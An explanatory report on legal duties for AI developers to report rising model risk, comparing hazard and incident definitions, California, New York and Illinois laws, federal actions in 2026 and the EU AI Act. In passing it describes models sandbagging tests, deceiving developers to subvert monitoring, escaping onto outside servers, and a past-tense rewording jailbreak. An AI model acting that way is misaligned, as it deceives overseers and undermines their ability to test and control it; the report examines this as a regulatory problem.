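# Duties to report a rise in an AI model's risk: design and precedents

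## What is a duty to report a rise in an AI model's risk?

A duty to report is a legal obligation to give an authority specified information within a set time, without waiting for the authority to ask. Airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices have long had such duties, and some jurisdictions now impose them on companies that build AI models. Most of these laws concern accidents. A duty to report a rise in risk would apply before anyone is harmed, when someone learns that a model has become more dangerous or was always more dangerous than people thought.

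Suppose a company is testing a new model before release. Its previous model could find flaws in software but needed an expert to turn them into working attacks. The new model can do both without help, even against well-defended systems. It runs on the company's own servers, and no customer has used it. Only the company's staff and an outside firm that helped with the tests know what it can do.

Something close to this happened in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests of an unreleased model, Astra, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the announcement to August 7 and adds that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.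 On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did reach the critical level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI said it spoke up in August because it thought transparency was important. That spring, its competitor Anthropic had briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials before announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic for briefing the government and withholding the model from the public. These cases are only partly reassuring,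 because both companies chose to speak, and outsiders have no way to count the cases in which a company stayed silent.

### Who knows, and why they might not tell

A model's developer is the company that trains or substantially modifies it. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Some evaluators are private, and some, like the UK's AI Security Institute, are part of a government. The authority is whichever public body receives the report.

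Evaluations are meant to measure what a model can do (its capabilities) and how it tends to behave (its propensities). Current methods do neither reliably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer using shortcuts, which inflates its score. In some experiments, models have also done worse on tests than they could, a pattern known as sandbagging. Test results can therefore overstate or understate a model's risk, which makes a reporting duty based on them less reliable.

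A model's risk profile is what people know at a given time about the harms the model could cause, how likely those harms are and how well the safeguards hold. It includes more than test scores. Because it depends on what people know, it can get worse while the model stays the same. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rewording a harmful request, such as by putting it in the past tense, got it past a model's safety training. Anyone who learns of such a trick should consider the model more dangerous than before.

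Outsiders rarely discover a rise in an unreleased model's risk. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations, but they leave much of this unpublished. The most capable systems are often unavailable to the public, and an independent lab can't build its own copy to check because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

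Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company. Outsiders can learn about a released model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. They have no such evidence about a model that only employees use, so regulators cannot tell which internal models exist, what they can do or what staff use them for unless the company tells them. The internal version of a model may also be riskier than the released one. Developers often keep "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let internal models read company code or launch training runs. For contrast, Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

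*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons a developer might keep a finding to itself. A report could reveal commercial secrets or hurt the company's reputation. It could also expose the company to lawsuits, and a company that knows it will have to disclose its test results may test less rigorously. A developer that reports while its competitors stay quiet also takes the business risk alone. The incentives to report are weak, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

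Voluntary promises leave developers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The developer itself judges whether the model has reached that level, whether the risk is unmitigated and which information is relevant. The company in the opening example could keep this promise without reporting anything if it trusted its own security measures.

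### Hazard, near miss and harm

Safety engineers divide the path from danger to damage into stages. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, adapt the stages to AI, and the hacking model can illustrate each of them:

- A *hazard* is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. The model on the company's servers, able to break into well-defended systems, is a hazard.
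- A *hazardous situation* is a hazard in an environment where it could do harm. Releasing the model to the public creates one.
- A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally through circumstances outside the system's control. Someone uses the model to attack a hospital, which happens to have fixed the flaw the night before.
- A *harm event* is the same attack on a hospital that had not fixed it.

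In Wei and Heim's scheme, only near misses and harm events count as incidents, because they are things that happen, whereas hazards and hazardous situations are conditions. People can notice an incident by its effects, but a hazard that has had no effects yet comes to light only if someone looks for it, through evaluations, audits or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). An authority that hears only about incidents will therefore miss the kind of danger in the opening example.

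A rise in a model's risk profile is usually a hazard in this sense, but the line between a hazard and a hazardous situation is less clear when a company uses the model internally. A helpful-only model with write access to the company's code could already do damage there, so it arguably counts as a hazardous situation months before any release.

Definitions of AI incidents and hazards are not settled. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as involving actual harm and an AI hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that could plausibly lead to an incident. A hazard can therefore be either a near miss or a dangerous condition. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that legal instruments and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether an incident requires harm.

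Most incident laws focus on harm that has already happened. In the safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim studied, reporting is generally mandatory for severe harm and tends to be voluntary for near misses. AI law mostly follows the same pattern. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by realized harm, while California's definition, which New York adopted, also covers one kind of event before harm occurs, in which a model deceives its own developer.

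There is a decent argument for requiring reports only once harm has occurred, because deaths and outages are comparatively easy to define and a lower threshold can overwhelm the authority with reports of little use. Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harm events. But that estimate also supports a lower threshold, since it suggests that most of the evidence about how systems fail comes from events in which nobody was hurt. Hazards like the one in the opening example may be a more manageable category than near misses, because only a few companies build models at this level.

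### Three kinds of duty

Reporting duties differ in what triggers them. An *event-triggered* duty starts when something happens, such as an injury or the theft of a model. A *finding-triggered* duty starts when somebody learns something, such as a worrying test result. A *periodic* duty requires a report every few months, whether or not there is news.

Suppose the developer in the opening example gets its test result on January 10, begins using the model internally in February and releases it in May. On July 20, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

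Under an event-triggered duty with a 15-day deadline, the authority may hear nothing until August 4, almost seven months after the developer knew. By then the report can help with the investigation and perhaps prevent the next attack, but it comes too late to influence the developer's decisions about how to secure the model and whether to release it.

If a finding triggers the duty and the deadline is the same, the report is due by January 25, before internal use begins. The weakness of this design is that it can be unclear when a finding exists. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the critical level, and on September 1 it announced that the model did. The duty would have begun more than three weeks earlier if doubt were enough to trigger it than if it required a conclusion. A developer that doesn't want to report could also delay reaching a conclusion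 or never run the test.

Under a periodic duty, the January result goes into a first-quarter report, which arrives around April, after internal use began but before release. A result that comes in the day after a filing is not reported for about three months. The report's required contents also matter. Kwon and Casper find that the California and New York laws provide for quarterly summaries about internal use, but do not require the underlying evaluation data or define which changes to a model call for an update between reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that such reports cover internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance.

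Periodic reports don't require anyone to decide whether a finding is important enough to start a reporting deadline, and a missing report is easier to notice than an unreported finding. A series of reports also gives the authority a baseline, without which it is hard to tell whether a risk has risen. Of the three duties, however, only the one triggered by a finding would reliably inform the authority of the January test before the company put the model to use. A legislature can combine the duties, and California's law already requires both quarterly summaries and incident reports.

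### Where the idea came from

Early efforts at AI reporting collected harms after the fact. The best-known project, the AI Incident Database, had more than 2,000 reports by early 2024, but Kolt and colleagues criticized it and similar projects for not tracking anticipated risks. In 2023, leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. That October, an executive order from President Biden required developers of models above a certain computing threshold to hand over red-teaming results, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, built on these efforts in April 2024 by proposing a general reporting scheme. Evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities would be reportable in its own right, alongside accidents and near misses. Governments would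 receive full reports, while other developers and independent experts would receive the parts about risks and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any. The scheme could rest on voluntary commitments or on law. For the legal version, Kolt and colleagues recommend penalties for misreporting and a safe harbor, which protects those who report from some liability. They leave open whether a date or a capability threshold should start the duty, and warn that a threshold may be harder to define. Also in 2024, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

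### Seven dimensions for comparing regimes

Proposals for AI reporting are often vague about basic choices. Wei and Heim checked 30 papers and found that 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 13 did not specify who would report, who would receive the reports, or both. Only three papers covered all seven design dimensions that Wei and Heim drew from the research on incident reporting. The table lists these dimensions and applies each to the opening example.

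| Dimension | Options | In the opening example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Preparing for the new ability, or holding the developer to its obligations |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The developer, the evaluator or both report, to a regulator or to an agency with no power to punish |
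| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, because the model endangers outsiders; an outsider stealing the model would be a security matter |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Hazard |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory, if there is a duty at all |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for the developer; perhaps confidential for an individual tester |
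| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warning those who defend computer networks, auditing the safeguards or restricting the model |

The choices constrain one another. Wei and Heim argue that one system can seldom serve both learning and accountability, because people report less when they expect to be fined for what they report. Covering hazards also affects who should report. Some hazards can be found only by experts and red-teamers, so a hotline for the general public would miss them, and Wei and Heim suggest that these specialists may need their own channel. They class evaluators as third parties, a group that already reports in other fields. Doctors, for example, tell US health agencies about bad reactions to drugs.

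The framework sorts reporting systems without ranking them. Wei and Heim did no full cost-benefit analysis, and their cases are mostly American. The framework also has no dimension for time, so a duty to report within 24 hours and a duty to report within a year could have identical entries in all seven rows. This may be tolerable for harm that is already public, because the authority can learn of it from the news. But when only the developer and its evaluator know about a hazard, a useful comparison also has to record what triggers the reporting deadline and how long the developer has to report.

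## What must AI developers report in the United States?

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose a model's dangerous behavior or alarming new abilities before they cause concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* The binding duties specific to AI come from three state laws: California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on January 1, 2027. New York and Illinois borrowed most of their wording from California, so the three laws are mostly alike.

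These laws require developers to report certain kinds of serious harm and one kind of deception by a model. Discovering that a model is more dangerous than the developer thought does not alone count as an incident, but the developer may have to mention it in a regular summary of its risk assessments. This is the closest US law comes to a duty to report a changed risk profile. Since October 2026 the White House has also demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

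### Who has to report

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, defines these as people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Because beginning to train is enough, the law covers models that no customer has used, such as the hacking model in the opening example (if it was large enough). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

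California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones. A startup with billions in funding and little revenue could train a frontier model, ignore the reporting duty and face no fine under the law. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", which is reasonable, but a company can have low revenue and still be at the frontier.

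New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and also limit fines to large developers. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, and its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

None of the three laws requires outside evaluators to report what they find. An evaluator can use the reporting channel that each state must offer to the public, but that channel is for critical safety incidents, and most worrying test results do not qualify.

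### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It can be any of the following:

- *Compromised weights.* Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophic harm.* Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
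- *Loss of control.* Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- *Deception.* A model deceives its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions described below.

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already public don't count, nor do risks from lawful federal government activity.

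Developers must report compromised weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control only after harm has occurred. If a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report until someone died or was injured. The same would be true if a model escaped onto outside servers and ran there for a month, unless the escape also met the test for deception.

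Deception is the exception, because it requires no harm. It does require all of these elements:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer. Deceiving a customer or another company is not enough.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.
4. The manner of the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

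Testers try to provoke deception all the time, and without the exclusion for evaluations, they might have to file a report whenever they succeeded. But the exclusion also exempts the setting in which a developer is most likely to catch a deceptive model. As worded, it leaves some tests subject to the reporting duty. If a model tricks its monitors during a chemistry test, for example, the developer can't claim that the test was designed to elicit deception.

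The incident definition refers to a rise in risk only in the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the laws set no baseline for the increase. It could be relative to the developer's previous model or to what the developer previously believed about this model. The second reading seems more natural, since a model caught deceiving its monitors shows that the risk was higher than anyone had thought. On either reading, the rise counts only if deception reveals it, so a jump in hacking ability is not an incident, and neither is the discovery of a trick that defeats the model's safeguards.

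The emergence of an advanced capability is not one of the four reportable incidents in either California or New York. This fits awkwardly with the California legislature's reasons for its law. The legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models, and New York's findings repeat the phrase.

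Under these laws, neither the January test result in the opening example nor the start of internal use in February is an incident. Even the July attack on the hospital might not count as a critical safety incident that the developer must report, even if several patients died. A human criminal directed the attack, so the model arguably did not act without human oversight, and it did not escape anyone's control. The developer would still be wise to ask a lawyer before deciding not to report the attack.

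### Deadlines, recipients and fines

The laws differ more in their procedures than in their definitions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
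| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
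| First annual summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York and Illinois allow much less time than California, but when the deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. California's SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it had only suspicions until its investigation ended, and take weeks to finish the investigation. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief, even if it has not formally concluded anything. This addresses part of the problem of delayed conclusions that OpenAI's Astra announcements illustrated, but a developer that cannot rule something out may still not have enough evidence to reasonably believe it.

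The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A developer that learned of an imminent danger without such an incident would have no 24-hour duty under these laws. The urgent report also goes to a different recipient from other incident reports. The developer must choose an authority appropriate to the type of incident, which may be the police or a public safety agency.

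The reports can be very short. Each state's reporting channel must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. The laws do not require the developer to explain the cause, attach evidence or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

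Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines, which also cover false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to publish required documents. The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits under them. Morrison Foerster's law-firm summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, confirms this and the fine amounts for Illinois. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and trivial for the biggest developers. If the fines deter anyone, it will probably be through the bad publicity that comes with a lawsuit.

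### Summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also requires reports even when no incident has occurred. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the frontier models it uses internally, by default every three months. New York and Illinois have the same requirement.

This periodic duty is the only part of these laws through which a state could learn of a growing danger before a model is released. If a developer found in one quarter that its internal models could not evade its monitoring, and in the next that they could, the two summaries should differ, and officials could ask why.

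The duty has several weak points, though. First, it covers only risk "resulting from internal use". In the opening example, the obvious danger is that criminals will use the hacking model after its release. A developer could assess that danger when planning the release and leave it out of the internal-use summary, which might discuss only what the model could do on the company's own network.

The word "any" is another problem, because a developer that has done no assessment has nothing to summarize. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess the risks of internal use. But each developer writes its own framework, so it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess those risks.

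The schedule is also flexible. In California, a developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" of its own by informing the state in writing. New York and Illinois modestly improve on this by requiring the state to agree to the change. All three laws mention "written updates, as appropriate" without making clear whether a developer should update the state about its risks or only about its schedule. The phrase could oblige a developer to report an important change between summaries only if it refers to risks.

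### Other provisions that reveal risk

Large developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. In the opening example, this report would come out in May, four months after the test. Because the requirement depends on a release, new findings about an unchanged model don't trigger it. If a researcher found a way around the safeguards in June, the developer would not have to publish a new report.

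SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they define capability thresholds and check whether a model has reached them, but it does not require them to tell anyone when a model crosses one. However, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluator METR, points out that the commitments in a framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. So if a company promised in its framework to notify the government within a week of a model crossing a threshold, it would create a finding-triggered duty for itself, which the attorney general could enforce. But companies choose what to promise, and they can word a promise so vaguely that it is hard to violate.

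SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report on their own initiative. They may tell the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. No harm needs to have occurred. A tester on the company's staff could therefore have gone to the attorney general in January about a danger that the company had no duty to report as an incident. This protection is useful, but it leaves the decision to report to an individual who may be risking a career.

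### How the state laws are working

Little is known about SB 53's first year. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from California's Office of Emergency Services, describes a portal that accepts confidential incident reports from developers and members of the public, as well as the internal-use summaries. California's public records law does not apply to any of these reports. The first official information about incidents should come in the office's annual summary, which is due from January 1, 2027 and must be anonymized and aggregated. If the office has received only two or three reports, it may have trouble saying much about them without revealing which companies sent them.

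*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies get to verify what the companies claim. It lists sorting incident information by urgency among the choices California still has to make, and says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That need is hard to dispute, given how few events the definition covers.

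California's legislature can change the definition of "critical safety incident" at any time, but nobody is required to recommend updates to it. By contrast, from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

New York has more room to adjust its reporting rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act authorizes the new office in the Department of Financial Services to write implementing rules and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power, without a new statute, to require developers to report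 dangerous findings. A developer would probably object that the legislature chose four categories of incident and that the office cannot add a fifth.

New York's first visible step has been registration, which the state had opened to large developers by November 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must include details of the company's ownership and three contact people, but it need not cover the risks of the company's models. The filings will still give the office a list of the companies it should expect reports from.

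### Federal reporting rules before 2026

The federal government came closer in 2024 to a general duty to report risk than it has since. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the order's reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the states later adopted.

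In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about its training activities, its security, who held the model's weights and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

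This would have been a periodic duty, like the states' internal-use summaries. It would have improved on those summaries by covering red-team results whether or not they concerned internal use, and by having the government ask the questions. In the opening example, the bureau could have learned about the January test in the spring, before the release in May. But the department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

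### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The next federal effort, an executive order of June 2026, called for an officially voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged anyway. On June 12, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1.

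Early access is in some ways better than a report, since officials can test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. But it is tied to a planned release, so it may miss models that a company uses only internally. It's also hard to judge how much the framework requires in practice, because the administration would not release details, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

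### The White House demand of October 2026

In October 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a federal task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). On October 9, after Anthropic told the Force about past incidents in which its models had misused government and other systems, the Force's leaders issued a statement to the whole industry. They wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional" (full text in Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

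As written, the demand is far broader than the state laws. It applies to all AI companies, whatever their revenue or computing power, and it isn't limited to incidents that injure people. But the statement doesn't define an incident, set a deadline more precise than "immediately" or list what a report should contain. A company could reasonably wonder whether it has to report every time a model tries to get around a restriction. A test result like the one in the opening example probably falls outside the demand, because a new ability is not an incident in the ordinary sense.

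The legal basis is just as unclear. The Force's leaders cited the government's responsibility to protect its systems and the public, along with a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. They named no statute, whereas Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act. The memorandum is probably the accord that company leaders signed in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called that accord "morally binding", which suggests that a court could not enforce it.

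Curi and colleagues found no clear enforcement mechanism or penalty in the statement. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The government could still put pressure on a company that stayed silent. One of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella note that this authority could apply to a company suspected of misrepresenting the safety of its AI by concealing known dangers. The June export controls showed that the administration is also willing to use general powers against a particular developer. These powers may lead companies to cooperate, but they are a poor substitute for a reporting duty because they don't specify what a company must report. A company that has said nothing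 misleading may not have broken any rule by staying silent.

The demand probably doesn't change what companies must report to the states either. California may allow developers to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own incident-reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. A statement without definitions would be unlikely to qualify, because a state could hardly compare it with its own law.

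A more concrete reporting system may follow. The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and another of the Force's leaders, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A system that covered jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, would include some hazards that the state laws omit. However, the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, and without one, reporting might be voluntary.

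### Bills in Congress

Congress could grant the missing legal authority. Merken and Scarcella mention one bill that would require companies to report dangerous model behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

Two larger proposals would give the government information mainly through evaluations and control over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

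A requirement to get approval before release would in effect be a reporting duty, since a developer would presumably have to show the regulator its test results. In the opening example, the developer would do this some time before May, and the regulator could refuse permission. But the government would not learn from this requirement alone about the model that staff began using in February, or about a safeguard that failed after approval. A bill would need a separate reporting duty to cover those cases.

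Neither bill had become law as of December 4, 2026. Neither would override stronger state laws, so the duties in California, New York and Illinois could still apply if Congress passed either bill.

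## What must AI developers report in the European Union and elsewhere?

The European Union comes closer than the United States to a duty to report a rise in risk, but mainly through a voluntary code. The EU AI Act, the law behind the code, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the European Commission that such a model exists and to report serious incidents. Several leading developers have also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to submit a detailed report on each model and to update it when their reasons for accepting the model's risk no longer hold. These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

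### Crossing the threshold

The relevant duties in the EU AI Act cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notification can arrive before training ends.

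If the developer in the opening example planned to sell its model in Europe, the AI Office would probably have known before the January test that the model existed. It would not have known that the model could break into well-defended systems, because the notification only has to show that the model meets the condition.

The threshold is also becoming a less informative sign of risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, comes with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold or considering capabilities as well as computing power. If the Commission does neither, an Article 52 notification will be weak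 evidence that a model is unusually dangerous.

### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, in the wording quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law-firm commentary. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

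- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list of serious incidents includes only outcomes, so a worrying test result doesn't count, and neither does a broken safeguard that nobody has exploited. The drafters could have written the list more broadly, as the EU's rules on medical devices also count events that *might* have led to a death.

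For harm that does occur, the EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than the American ones. One death is enough, and the harm can be indirect. The July attack on the hospital, which might not be reportable in California, would probably be a serious incident in the EU if a patient died, even though a human criminal directed it. The duty also applies before release. *Recital 115* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A preamble isn't binding, but courts use it to interpret the law.

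The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" is. The Code does, and its deadlines depend on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

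The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The deadlines apply even if the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation.

The Code's five-day deadline seems to go further than the law, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches or model weights. If a thief copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, the developer would have five days to report it under the Code, but no duty to report it as an incident in California. However, the Code's glossary says that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording, so a developer could argue that a harmless theft isn't a serious incident and that the five-day deadline never started. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch,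 2026) warns that future incidents may not be reportable, even though the Act covered the one that OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office in 2026.

The reports are far more demanding than the "short and plain statement" that the American states require. The initial report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's role, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days of resolution. The Commission has published a template for these reports, but act legal points out that it has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is an odd omission for a staged system.

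The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the EU does not require an independent external investigation, so no one outside the company has to check its account of what went wrong.

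### The report on each model

Signatories of the Code must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The core of the report is a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the developer allowed for error. The developer must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold.

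The AI Office also gets much of the evidence behind the argument. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples could show, for example, that a model failed a test because of a technical fault, which a score alone would not show. The developer must compare the risk the model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses when testers have drawn out its full abilities. It must also attach available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe how its next models may differ from the current ones. Only national security laws can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy.

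This is a much better basis for judging risk than the summaries American states receive, but it arrives late. In the opening example, the AI Office would receive the January result in May. A model the company never released would not need a Model Report, even if its staff used it widely.

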